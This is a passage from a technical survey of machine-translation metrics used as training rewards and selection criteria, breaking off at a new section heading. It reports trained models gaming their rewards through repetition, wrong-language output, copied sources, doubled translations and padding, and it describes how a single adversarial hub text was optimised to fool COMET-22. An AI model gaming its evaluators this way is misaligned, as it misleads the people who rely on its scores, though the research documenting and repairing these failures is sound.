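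The review's odd wording may also help explain its high score. It is full of abbreviations such as "bzw." ("or rather") and "ggf." ("if applicable"), and it contains the invented word "hilfehilfsbereit". An ordinary guest would be unlikely to write this way. If BLEURT gave any hotel review a high score, training could have settled on ordinary praise for a clean and comfortable room. Instead, the system seems to have started from a familiar kind of sentence and drifted towards wording that scored even better. This could be tested by scoring ordinary reviews from the corpus against unrelated references. High scores would point to the subject matter as the cause, and low scores to the odd wording.

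### Scoring text by its probability

BARTScore has a more obvious weakness, because the formula itself favours certain texts. *BARTScore* (2021) defines the score of a text y given another text x as a weighted sum of log probabilities, one for each token:

BARTScore = Σ wₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

BART, a text-generation model, supplies the token probabilities, and in practice every token has the same weight. The precision version of the score measures the probability of the system's output given the reference, and the recall version measures the probability of the reference given the output. A third version uses no reference and measures the probability of the output given the source.

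When the output is y, the score rewards text that is easy to predict, and few things are easier to predict than repetition. Suppose BART gives each word of a good translation a probability of 0.3, so that the average log probability is −1.20. Now take an output that repeats "Mallorca!" thirty times. The first occurrence is a surprise, with a probability of, say, 0.0001. By then the pattern is set, and each of the other 29 gets 0.95. The average is

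(log 0.0001 + 29 × log 0.95) / 30 = −0.36

which is much better than the good translation. These numbers are invented, and they treat "Mallorca!" as a single token, but they show how the cost of one absurd word disappears in a long repetition.

For translation into English, Yan and colleagues combined the two directions, so the reference also had to be probable given the output. A page of "Mallorca!" should score badly on that half, but the gain on the other half was apparently large enough to make up for it. For translation out of English, they used only the probability of the output given the source, which leaves out the reference.

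The universal suffixes come from the recall direction, where each term in the sum measures how probable a word of the reference is, given the output as context. If the output is a correct translation, the reference is already probable. Appending a string of nonsense adds no terms to the sum, so it lowers the score only if it makes the reference's words less probable. Yan and colleagues found suffixes that do not have this effect, so the recall direction does not penalize them.

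Scores from a newer metric give this explanation some independent support. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tested metrics on very poor translations, which WMT competitions rarely include. It compared the scores of that year's competition systems with those of a Japanese–Chinese system saved at several points early in training, when its output was still repetitive and nonsensical. UvA-MT, a metric that uses the average probability a language model assigns to the output's tokens, rated the worst of these early versions about as highly as the competition systems. Knowles and colleagues don't say why, but a probability score should be expected to overrate repetitive text.

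UvA-MT also did badly on empty sources, where any output is an error. It scored longer outputs higher than single words, and it placed some whole passages near the middle of the range for real translations. Polycand-2, a metric built on COMET, showed the same trend. COMETKiwi and MetricX-25 also had some trouble ranking the poorest translations, although neither scores text by its probability. The formula is therefore one of several reasons metrics overrate nonsense.

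In the first edition of this test, *Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC23)*, Lo, Larkin and Knowles (2023) noticed that some metrics gave particular scores very often. The same research group later compared these "universal scores" to universal translations. Knowles and colleagues saw no universal scores in the 2025 metrics.

BLEURT predicts a rating and never computes the probability of the output, so none of this applies to it directly, and the formula that explains "Mallorca!" cannot explain the hotel review.

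### Points that lie close to everything

A fixed answer can also score well because it resembles the average of all the right answers. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia, 2020) demonstrated this with word-matching metrics on tasks other than translation. For each dataset, the paper identified the training sentence that earned the highest BLEU score when used as the answer to every test item. On a set of short videos with up to 41 reference captions each, "A man is playing" scored 30.6 BLEU, compared with 47.9 for a strong captioning system. In a dialogue test, "Where do you want to go?" scored 3.8, compared with 4.5 for a trained baseline. BERTScore, which compares word vectors, also gave such sentences surprisingly high scores.

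Captions are short and alike, so a bland caption shares words with many of them. Translations of news sentences have far fewer words in common, and the hotel review's BLEU score is close to zero. Neural metrics, however, compare vectors with hundreds of dimensions, where one text's vector can be close to those of very many other texts that it doesn't visibly resemble.

This is the hubness problem. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) describes hubness as a high-dimensional phenomenon in which a few points, the hubs, appear in the nearest-neighbour lists of a disproportionate number of others. A short calculation shows why the middle of the data is a likely place for them. Let a and b be two points drawn independently from the same distribution, with mean μ and total variance V. Their average squared distances are

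E|a − b|² = 2V  and  E|a − μ|² = V

The distance from a typical point to the mean is therefore about 0.71 times the distance between two typical points. In two or three dimensions this hardly matters, because distances vary so much that every point still has closer neighbours than the mean. If the data vary fairly independently in many dimensions, the distances stay close to their averages, so the mean is closer to almost every point than almost any other point is.

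The effect is also measurable in real embeddings, although they are less tidy. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) examined ImageBind, a network that represents images and text in one vector space. An image and its own caption had an average cosine similarity of 0.311, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The centre of all the captions had an average similarity of 0.454 with the individual captions. An attacker could alter an image to move its vector towards this centre, which raised its average similarity with the captions to 0.392, higher than the average for their correct images.

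Text is harder to attack than images. An attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts, and so can follow the gradient of the score. In text, an attacker can only swap whole tokens, and most vectors near the centre may not correspond to any text.

### A universal translation for COMET

Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025), in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, found a way round this and used it on COMET-22. They wanted the text h with the highest total score over a whole test set,

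h* = argmax Σ S(h; x, y)

where x is a source sentence, y its reference translation and S the COMET score. Nobody can try every possible text, so they approximated the answer.

Deguchi and colleagues began with a vector instead of a text, which is possible because COMET encodes the output separately from the source and the reference. They set the output's vector to the average of the reference vectors, then adjusted it over 10,000 steps to raise the total score, keeping the network and all the source and reference vectors fixed. A second network, trained to reconstruct a sentence from its COMET vector, then turned the result into 1,024 candidate texts, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score.

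Finally, they refined this text one token at a time, trying all of the roughly 250,000 tokens in COMET's vocabulary at each position and keeping any that raised the total. They went through the text repeatedly until no single replacement helped. For English–Japanese, this took 140 replacements and a little under two hours on eight graphics processors.

The text before refinement is a readable Japanese sentence, meaning roughly that something called "Zabaraa" had also been wondering what its characteristics were, and that this was not contrary to expectations. The refined hub text is gibberish. It starts with the Czech word for "business" and contains fragments of Burmese, Chinese and Thai, with a Japanese phrase in the middle meaning "whether to provide a strong message every time". COMET-22 gives it 91.7 out of 100 as a translation of "But the new ones cover that area just fine."

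Deguchi and colleagues tuned one text for each language pair on the WMT 2023 test set and scored it on the held-out 2024 set. They compared it with M2M100, a general translation model that translated each source sentence separately. COMET scores are multiplied by 100.

| Output | English–Japanese COMET | English–Japanese chrF | English–German COMET | English–German chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100, a translation for each source | 71.4 | 21.4 | 66.0 | 46.6 |
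| Best vector, with no text attached | 91.1 | – | 97.1 | – |
| Readable text before refinement | 61.3 | 4.2 | 46.6 | 16.3 |
| Hub text after refinement | 79.1 | 2.7 | 67.8 | 12.6 |

One fixed text scored higher than the real translations in both languages, by 7.7 points in Japanese and 1.8 in German. Its scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 6.9 in Japanese compared with 15.4 for M2M100. Not all of its scores were high, and the lowest on a Japanese test case was 42.5.

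M2M100 is a weak baseline. Deguchi and colleagues used the 418-million-parameter version, and the best system in the 2023 English–Japanese competition scored 88.2. The hub text scored 83.1 on that test set, higher than six of the competing systems, but Deguchi and colleagues had tuned it on that set. In German it was further from the top. It scored 68.4 on the 2023 test set, while Zouhar and colleagues measured 83.7 for Online-A with the same COMET model. Perhaps the better comparison is with unrelated human sentences, which scored 37.3 on that set in Zouhar and colleagues' measurements, about 30 points below the hub text.

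The text that Deguchi and colleagues found for English–Japanese worked only partly in other languages. They scored it on three other directions from the 2023 competition, and it got 63.4 for Japanese–English, 62.1 for English–German and 60.7 for German–English, each time below M2M100 and by up to 15 points. But on the German pairs, unrelated German sentences score only about 37 and unrelated English ones about 33. The text scores far higher than these even though it contains no German, so much of what COMET-22 overrates in it doesn't depend on the language.

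COMET therefore has universal translations, although it had looked stable when Yan and colleagues used it as a reward. Zouhar and colleagues had already mistakenly credited that study with finding universal translations for COMET, but it found them only for BLEURT and BARTScore. The two results are compatible because Yan and colleagues used an older COMET model trained on MQM scores, and their method could only find texts that a translation system produces. A system whose word pieces come from English and German sentences is very unlikely to produce a mixture of Burmese and Thai. The readable texts, which a system might conceivably produce, scored well below M2M100's translations, so training would have been unlikely to favour them.

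Deguchi and colleagues argue that the readable text is the more worrying one because a filter would miss it. Their scores don't support that concern so far. The readable text scores 46.6 in German, about 20 points below a mediocre translation.

Hubness in the strict sense is a less certain explanation. A hub is a point close to many others, but COMET's score is not a distance. COMET's final layers also receive the output's vector on its own, so they could give high scores to certain output vectors whatever the reference is, even if those vectors aren't near any others. Deguchi and colleagues show that one text scores well against almost all references, but they don't report how close its vector is to the references' vectors, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

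The geometric account needs even more adjustment for BLEURT, which represents the output and the reference together as one vector, so the output alone has no fixed position that could be central. The hotel review may similarly push that joint vector towards the high-scoring region whatever the reference is, but this is a conjecture. Deguchi and colleagues attacked only COMET-22 in this study. Their search for a vector wouldn't work on BLEURT without changes, but their token-by-token refinement would, because it needs only a score.

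The case for hubness is stronger when the score is just the similarity between two vectors. CLIP, a network that places images and captions in one vector space, scores a caption by how similar its vector is to the image's. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) also searched for a hub text in CLIP, in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*. The single text they found scored at least as high as the human-written captions for many images in two captioning datasets.

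## Training on metrics that see no reference: copied sources and wrong languages

Deguchi and colleagues had to find a text that scored well against a whole test set of reference translations. High scores are easier to reach on a QE metric, which compares the output only with the source. Output that keeps the source's meaning can score well even if it is in the wrong language or copied from the source. Developers still train on QE metrics because this requires only untranslated text, which is much easier to collect than human translations.

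Yan and colleagues trained small networks that could only translate. More recent studies train large language models, which can also paraphrase, add explanations or answer in another language, so training has a wider range of outputs to reinforce.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each source sentence, the model samples a group of outputs, and the reward function scores each one. As Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, set out, the training program then calculates an advantage for every output:

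A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the output's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. As in minimum risk training, outputs with rewards above the mean become more likely and those with rewards below it become less likely.

The difference is the division by the standard deviation. If seven outputs in a group of eight get the same reward and the eighth gets one point more, the eighth has an advantage of +2.65 and the others have −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the eighth were ahead by only a hundredth of a point. A metric that scores a bad output slightly above the rest can therefore move the model as far as one that scores a good output far above the rest.

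GRPO restrains changes to the model in two ways. It limits how much a single update can gain by changing an output's probability, and it subtracts a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the original model's.

### Training on MetricX alone

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve translation for languages with few human translations. They worked mainly with LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open multilingual language model with 8 billion parameters, and used MetricX-24 without reference translations as the reward. They reversed the sign of MetricX scores, so 0 is still the best score but −25 is the worst.

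The training data came from news text in 22 languages. Liu and colleagues kept the 1,016 translation directions in which the model scored between 1 and 20 spBLEU, meaning it was weak but not hopeless, and took 250 sentences for each, or 254,000 in total. The model produced eight outputs per sentence. They then tested it on FLORES-101, a multilingual test set, in 1,414 directions into and out of seven languages, including English, Arabic and Swahili.

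The share of the model's outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% before training to 92.43% after training on MetricX alone. The spBLEU score fell from 15.73 to 1.47 for translation out of the seven languages, and from 18.81 to 3.27 for translation into them. A KL penalty with a small weight of 0.01 did not prevent this.

xCOMET fell from 65.73 to 0.01 out of 100 for translation out of the seven languages, but only because Liu and colleagues gave every output in the wrong language the minimum score. A score of 0.01 also implies that almost no output was in the right language, which doesn't quite fit the figure of 92.43%. The difference may arise because they calculated xCOMET only for the languages it supports.

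This is a different failure from the hotel review. Judging by the examples Liu and colleagues print, the outputs still depended on their sources and often conveyed the meaning quite well. But they weren't translations into the language the prompt had asked for.

### What MetricX overlooks

Like COMET, MetricX has no input for the target language. In one example, it gave a Portuguese translation of an English sentence −1.85, fairly close to perfect, although the target language was Spanish. In another, it gave a Korean translation −2.36 when the target language was Chinese. xCOMET gave the same Korean text 97.90 out of 100.

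Switching to another language presumably helps when the model writes that language better. A model with poor Xhosa and good English can convey more of the source in English. The model was weak in the training directions, so this must have come up often.

The wrong-language outputs were also common enough for training to reinforce them from the start. If they occurred independently at the original rate of 7.67%, about 47% of the groups of eight would contain at least one. The errors probably cluster in the harder languages, where an even larger share of groups would contain one.

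Paraphrasing the source can score better still. One English source was about how Jamie Siminoff started the doorbell company Ring after he couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage. The model was supposed to translate it into Chinese, but one output paraphrased it in English. MetricX scored that output −0.66, better than the −3.59 it gave a Japanese translation. When a metric compares meaning across languages, hardly anything can match the source more closely than text in the same language, and an exact copy is the extreme case. Liu and colleagues report that a QE model gives a repeated source a perfect score. They don't say how much of the 92.43% consists of copies, paraphrases or translations into a third language.

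*Translation with Thought* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a model trained to reason before it translates. To maximise semantic similarity, the model produced vague paraphrases or copied tokens from the source. The remedy was to combine BLEU with COMET in the reward. Both kinds of score then rose together in 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, but because BLEU was part of the reward, its rise is only weak evidence of better translation.

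MetricX also gives additions only small penalties on its 25-point scale. One Spanish output for the tuberculosis sentence scored −3.11 despite adding that the bacterium resists most conventional antibiotics and requires special drugs. A Chinese output for the doorbell sentence scored −3.70 with an added claim that Ring's main business had been attracting customers with doorbells. Liu and colleagues also report omissions but give no scored example.

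None of these examples includes the score of a correct translation, so they show that MetricX scores faulty outputs leniently, but not that it scores them better than correct ones. The training result is stronger evidence that it does, because GRPO reinforces only outputs that score above their group's mean.

In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, with MetricX-24's reference-free (QE) score as the only reward. The model learned to write its translation twice, in one example with a Chinese label meaning "Chinese translation" between the copies. MetricX-24 is a hybrid metric, trained both with and without references. When there is a reference, the input is a single text that contains the source, the output and the reference. Liu and colleagues think the second copy functions as a reference, which the first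 copy matches perfectly. The example with the label scored −2.91, although it mistranslates USA Gymnastics as the "American sports association".

The small model did this in 100% of its outputs, but Qwen3-8B and LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca never did it. Perhaps the larger models seldom repeat themselves, so their groups contained no repetition to reinforce. Liu and colleagues did not test their explanation separately. An earlier version of MetricX also tended to overrate doubled translations, so part of the effect may come from a more general tendency to overrate repeated text.

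### Adding a language check and word alignment

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward by adding two checks to MetricX, and they call the resulting method WALAR:

r = −25, if the output is in the wrong language
r = Q + 20W, otherwise

Q is the MetricX score, and W is a word-alignment score between 0 and 1. The language check uses GlotLID, a program that recognises more than 1,600 languages. An output in the wrong language gets −25 however well it conveys the meaning.

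For the word alignment, a multilingual network called BGE-M3 converts each word of the source and the output into a vector. The program links two words when their vectors are similar enough in both directions. With L links between a source of m words and an output of n words, the share of linked words is L/n in the output and L/m in the source. W is the harmonic mean of these two shares, which simplifies to

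W = 2L / (m + n)

If a ten-word source and a ten-word translation have nine links, W is 0.9. If the model adds ten invented words without any new links, W falls to 18/30, or 0.6. Because W is multiplied by 20, the translation loses 6 points, about twice what MetricX deducted in total from the padded Spanish sentence. Omissions also lower the score. A five-word output with five links gets a W of 0.67 and loses almost 5 points compared with the full translation.

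The word alignment score can encourage outputs that mix two languages, because a word copied from the source aligns very well with itself. GlotLID often failed to detect these outputs, so Liu and colleagues added MaskLID, a program that finds passages in a second language. They removed those passages before calculating W and checking the language.

The table compares the rewards on LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca. The last two columns are averages for translation out of the seven languages.

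| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET, with wrong-language outputs at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX alone | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human references | 0% | 62.0 | – | – |

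The language check fixed the wrong-language problem almost by itself. xCOMET then rose above its original level, but spBLEU stayed more than 3 points below its own. Liu and colleagues attribute the low spBLEU score to additions. The output lengths support this only partly, because the original model's outputs were already 34% longer than the references, compared with 27% with the language check. Training on MetricX therefore seems to have left most of the existing excess length in place, and something else must have lowered spBLEU below its starting point, perhaps freer wording or invented content that replaced real content.

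Word alignment reduced the excess length to 5% and raised spBLEU to 18.11, while xCOMET hardly changed. A developer who relied only on xCOMET would have chosen the model without word alignment.

The short outputs under MetricX alone are harder to interpret because most of them were in the wrong language. Liu and colleagues use token length to measure additions and omissions, but language models usually split English into fewer tokens than less common languages. A shift towards English could therefore shorten the outputs even if nothing was omitted.

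The weight of 20 was a compromise between metrics. On validation data, raising the weight from 0 to 5 improved spBLEU from 12.88 to 18.32, and raising it to 20 brought spBLEU to 19.71. Over the same range, MetricX worsened from −4.38 to −5.27. At a weight of 25, spBLEU fell to 16.66. Liu and colleagues chose the weight by spBLEU because it is not a learned metric, and they suspected that training had inflated the learned metrics' scores.

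With the repaired reward, average spBLEU over all 1,414 directions rose from 17.27 to 19.49. The average score from Gemini 3 Flash, a language model that judged the translations against references, rose from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100. Much of the spBLEU gain did not require GRPO. When Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations per sentence, kept the one with the best repaired reward and trained on it in the ordinary way, spBLEU reached 18.82. Two other language models gained less than one spBLEU point each from the full method. NLLB-200-1.3B, a smaller network built only for translation, still scored 24.32.

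Liu and colleagues also asked native speakers to compare translations from the repaired model with those from the original. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, the speakers preferred the repaired model in 42% of cases, rated the two equal in 34%, and preferred the original in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51%, 39% and 10%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of word alignment, because it left out the model trained with only MetricX and the language check. Some of the preference may also come from shortening outputs that were already too long before any training on MetricX.

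### When one reward outweighs another

Combining rewards can also cause wrong-language output. Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the sum of BLEURT and a Japanese readability score as the reward. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one case it output a shortened version of the English source, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT.

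BLEURT had a reference here and scored the output lower than a Japanese translation, which got 0.69. The readability score had more influence because it varied more between the outputs in a group. Ichihara and colleagues prove that the correlation between a reward and the advantage depends on how much that reward varies. For unrelated rewards, the correlation is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed rewards. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.05, their correlations with the advantage are 0.97 and 0.24, so training mostly follows the first.

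Their remedy is to convert each reward into an advantage separately and then add the advantages. On English–Japanese translation, GPT-4o-mini rated the model trained with this method better than the original model in 68.8% of cases, compared with 35.6% for the model trained with ordinary GRPO.

### An earlier repair with simple rules

In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already found that systems trained on QE metrics start translating into the wrong language or adding material. Their method, RAFT, is simpler than GRPO. For each source sentence, the system trains on whichever of its eight sampled translations has the best QE score.

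They tested three QE metrics on two systems, the language model LLaMA-2-7B and NLLB-200-1.3B, each with two groups of languages. They used BLEURT as the main check. With a QE version of COMET as the reward, BLEURT scores fell at some point in three of the four settings while the reward rose, and in one of those three they fell from the start.

One of their examples is a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. The correct English translation got a reward of 2.84. A version that added a list of invented rules, such as never drinking alone, got 5.60, and a German translation got 4.58. This is more direct evidence than the examples from Liu and colleagues because it includes the correct translation's score, which both faulty versions beat.

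The errors could also stay rare for most of a training run and then increase sharply near the end. Each round trains on translations that the previous version produced, so if a few translations with a fault score higher than the alternatives, the fault becomes more common in the next round. A check early in training can therefore miss the problem.

The worst case was NLLB on language pairs with little data. The table shows its scores before and after RAFT, with COMET-22 as a second check.

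| Direction | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 → 85.2 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 → 64.7 | 62.7 → 33.2 | 45.3 → 10.2 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 → 70.5 | 61.5 → 29.7 | 36.6 → 10.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 → 73.8 | 43.4 → 30.1 | 25.7 → 10.3 |
| Average | 71.2 → 73.6 | 59.4 → 41.4 | 39.5 → 20.7 |

Average COMET rose while BLEURT lost 18 points and chrF almost halved. He and colleagues inspected the outputs and found severe wrong-language errors. In Czech–Ukrainian, COMET rose by 16.5 points even though it had a Ukrainian reference. A reference evidently doesn't prevent COMET-22 from scoring this error highly, which is consistent with the high scores that Zouhar and colleagues measured for Ukrainian text in place of Russian. BLEURT had overrated the hotel review, but here its score fell as the translations got worse.

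He and colleagues curbed the problem by rejecting any candidate that a language-identification program found to be in the wrong language, or whose length relative to the source was unusual. The accepted range of length ratios covered only the most common half of the training pairs, so about half of the human translations would have failed the length rule. In the worst case, the two rules raised average BLEURT to 65.9, above the 59.4 from before RAFT.

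The rules helped less elsewhere. LLaMA-2 scored about 69.5 on the same languages with or without them, because plain RAFT had caused no trouble there. When NLLB was trained on languages with plenty of data, using UniTE as the reward, BLEURT fell from 61.2 to 61.0 without the rules and to 60.5 with them. He et al. suspect the cause is errors that neither rule covers, such as hallucinated content of a normal length. Liu et al. later added word alignment, which should catch some of these errors because an invented clause aligns with few source words, but they did not compare it with a length rule. Language identification is also unreliable for languages with very little text.

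He and colleagues also tried minimum risk training. The reward again rose while translation quality fell, and training remained unstable after they added a penalty for the same errors.

Professional translators then compared LLaMA-2's translations from before and after RAFT with the rules. They rated the later translation better or equal in 92.5% of cases for English–Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese–English. But LLaMA-2 had also improved on these languages without the rules, according to BLEURT and COMET, so the human study supports QE training in general more than it supports the rules.

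### Training a model to write difficult sources

Standard test sets have become too easy, so Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rewrite English sentences so that translation systems would handle them badly. Two systems translated the rewritten sentences into Italian, and COMETKiwi scored the translations. The main reward was five times the drop in the COMETKiwi score compared with the original sentence, capped at 2. Smaller rewards encouraged correct grammar, a similar length and a similar meaning.

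After 2,000 training steps, the rewritten sentences were still varied. One original sentence predicted that Guinness would lose its cool and ended "Cheers to that!" At step 2,500 the rewritten version ended "high-five to that!", and at step 3,000 it was "high-five" repeated seven times. By step 3,500, the word pair "high high" occurred 1,965 times in the rewritten test set and "high stake" 242 times. These counts use dictionary forms, so they include "high stakes". The most common pair in the original texts occurred 29 times.

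This collapse came from the reward that averaged the COMETKiwi scores of both translation systems, and the constraints were too weak to stop it. For the Guinness sentence, the average score was 0.57 originally, 0.495 at step 2,000 and 0.265 at step 3,000. The difficulty reward therefore rose from about 0.38 to 1.53, a gain of 1.15. Losing the original meaning could lower the total reward by at most 0.8, so repetition could still raise it unless the grammar and length terms made up the difference. The low scores may be partly correct, since the systems may translate a string of high-fives badly. Zogaj and colleagues note that such phrases could reveal real weaknesses in translation systems, but they leave the analysis to others.

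A model trained on another reward, Sentinel, failed differently, writing very long single sentences. Sentinel estimates difficulty from the source alone and gives harder texts lower scores. The model's average Sentinel score fell from −1.56 to −2.01, but its average COMETKiwi score rose from 0.63 to 0.66, so by that measure its texts had become slightly easier to translate. Sentinel would still have been a useful check on the other model. It scored the repeated high-fives at −0.17, close to the original's 0.09, while the version from step 2,000 scored −0.95.

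Zogaj and colleagues used the version from step 2,000. They chose it by watching for repeated word pairs and falling naturalness, because the COMETKiwi reward mostly kept improving after the text had begun to collapse. Ten native German speakers rated German translations of this version's sentences, although training had used only Italian. Translation quality averaged 41.3 out of 100, compared with 56.5 for the original sentences, so the sentences had become harder to translate by human judgement too. The naturalness of the English fell moderately, from 67.1 to 60.0.

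## Selecting among candidates: smaller errors that the metric misses

MBR decoding and reranking avoid the kind of collapse that Zogaj and colleagues saw because they leave the system's parameters unchanged, so a high score for a strange text doesn't make the system more likely to produce it for the next sentence. The metric's mistakes still affect which candidate is chosen, but when they lead to a bad choice, it is usually a fluent translation with a wrong detail.

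### How MBR decoding and reranking work

Translation systems normally use beam search or greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. For MBR decoding, the system instead samples many translations at random, according to its own probabilities. Each sample serves both as a candidate and as a pseudo-reference, a stand-in for the human translation that nobody has written yet. With candidates H and pseudo-references Y, the chosen translation is

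h* = argmax (1/|Y|) Σ u(h, y)

where u(h, y) is the metric's score for candidate h when y is the reference. The sum runs over the pseudo-references and the maximum over the candidates. Probable translations turn up more often among the samples, so they have more influence on the average.

Suppose a German sentence reports that a band split up in 1970, and the system samples three translations:

- A: "The group broke up in 1970."
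- B: "The band split up in 1980."
- C: "The band split in 1970."

The table gives invented scores from a metric that pays little attention to numbers. It leaves out each candidate's comparison with itself.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.830 |
| B | 0.84 | – | 0.93 | 0.885 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.93 | – | 0.875 |

B wins because its wording is close to both of the others, even though it is the only one with the wrong year. The metric gives the year too little weight for the other two candidates' agreement on it to change the result. If the metric deducted another 0.10 whenever two candidates had different years, the averages would be 0.780 for A, 0.785 for B and 0.825 for C, and C would win.

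A hotel review in the same pool would not normally be selected, because it resembles none of the other samples. But BLEURT-20 scored Yan and colleagues' review highly even against unrelated references, so MBR decoding with BLEURT-20 might pick that review if the system sampled it. The main protection is that an ordinarily trained system will seldom produce such a text when translating a news sentence.

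Reranking with a QE metric takes much less computation than MBR decoding. For 1,000 candidates, it needs 1,000 scores per sentence instead of a million. But reranking doesn't compare the candidates with each other, so it doesn't penalize a sample that differs from all the rest.

### Expert ratings of translations chosen with BLEURT

The strongest evidence that optimising for BLEURT can improve translation comes from MBR decoding. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, 2021) trained English–German and German–English systems with 375 million parameters on about 57 million sentence pairs each. They sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence in the WMT 2021 news test set and selected among them with five metrics: sentence-level BLEU, chrF, YiSi-1 and two versions of BLEURT. The later version, v0.2, uses the same RemBERT encoder as BLEURT-20.

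Nine professional translators used MQM to mark the errors in the outputs. A major error counted 5 points and a minor one 1 point, except for minor punctuation errors, which counted 0.1. The table gives the English–German results.

| Output | BLEURT v0.2 | BLEU | Log-probability under the system | Expert error score, lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 71.6 | 34.3 | −11.5 | 2.030 |
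| MBR with BLEU | 70.5 | 34.7 | −11.2 | 1.855 |
| MBR with chrF | 71.4 | 34.2 | −13.2 | 2.139 |
| MBR with YiSi-1 | 71.6 | 34.2 | −11.4 | 2.445 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 77.1 | 29.2 | −18.7 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 79.0 | 25.4 | −24.4 | 1.661 |
| Second human translation | 75.6 | 31.5 | −38.0 | 0.388 |

Selecting with BLEURT lowered the error score relative to beam search by 18% with v0.2 and by 23% with v0.1, and both differences were statistically significant. The translators found fewer major errors in the v0.2 output. Terms that didn't suit the context fell from 151 to 98, mistranslations from 70 to 58 and omissions from 18 to 7. Yan and colleagues' system collapsed in this same translation direction when they trained it on BLEURT.

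The translations that BLEURT selected were much less probable than the beam search output. The difference in log-probability is 12.9, a factor of about 400,000 if the logarithms are natural. The human translation was less probable still, so low probability is not a bad sign here. Freitag and colleagues give the example of a German sentence about an outbreak that came "mit Ansage", an idiom for something everyone could see coming. Beam search translated it word for word as "with announcement", while the human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", to which the system assigned far lower probabilities. Word-matching metrics favour the most common wording because it matches the most samples, so MBR decoding with BLEU stayed close to beam search.

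For German–English, BLEURT v0.2 lowered the error score from 0.345 to 0.272, but the difference was not significant. There were few errors left to remove, and the experts rated the human translation worse than every machine output because it contained critical mistakes.

Even in the English–German case, where MBR decoding improved on beam search, BLEURT overrated the translations it selected. It scored the MBR output 3.4 points above the second human translation, but the experts gave the MBR output more than four times as many error points as the human one. BLEURT had correctly ranked the same human translation above the beam search output.

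### What happens when the samples are poor

The benefit depended on the translation system. When Freitag and colleagues repeated the English–German experiment with a smaller network of 93 million parameters, MBR decoding raised the BLEURT score slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5. Professional translators, who this time rated whole translations from 0 to 6, gave the selected output 3.55 and the beam search output 4.31. With the larger network, MBR decoding had raised this rating from 4.47 to 4.67. Selection can therefore lower quality while raising the score, even though the system's parameters never change.

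Poor samples cause two problems because the samples serve as both candidates and pseudo-references. Freitag and colleagues separated these effects by taking candidates from one network and pseudo-references from the other. The BLEURT score was 76.2 when the large network supplied the candidates and the small network supplied the pseudo-references, and 73.0 when the roles were swapped. The quality of the candidates seems to matter more, although no human ratings were collected for this comparison.

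Reranking with QE metrics did worse than MBR decoding on the large network's samples. Reranking with COMET-QE-20, an early QE version of COMET, raised that metric's score from 36.0 for beam search to 60.6, compared with 39.7 for a human translation. The professional translators rated this output 4.05. They rated the output chosen with a newer version, COMET-QE-21, only 3.44, more than a point below beam search. Some of the chosen translations contained crucial errors, and others had nothing to do with the source.

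Selection can return an unrelated sentence if the system has sampled one and the metric overrates it. Freitag and colleagues sampled without excluding improbable words, and a thousand such samples can include some very bad translations. MBR decoding offers some protection because an unrelated sentence has to score well against all the ordinary translations in the pool.

Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this protection, though with word-matching metrics. They replaced some translations in the training data with copies of the source sentence. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, beam search copied the source about half the time, while MBR decoding did so less than 10% of the time. MBR decoding also returned fewer hallucinations on subjects absent from the training data. In both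 cases the faulty samples scored poorly when compared with the other samples.

Their experiments also show that translations selected with a metric reflect that metric's biases. The table shows the average length of the German–French translations in tokens. The two versions of chrF differ in how much weight they give to covering the reference (recall) compared with avoiding text that isn't in it (precision).

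| Output | Average length |
|---|---|
| Human reference | 20.19 |
| Beam search | 19.62 |
| MBR with BLEU | 19.55 |
| MBR with chrF, favouring precision | 18.02 |
| MBR with chrF, favouring recall | 20.89 |

The same samples gave translations that were 11% too short or 3% too long, depending on the metric's settings. MBR decoding also overused common words and underused rare ones, though less than beam search did. A rare word appears in few samples, so a candidate containing it matches few of the others. A learned metric that recognises synonyms may reduce this bias, but Müller and Sennrich did not test one.

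### Wrong numbers and names with COMET

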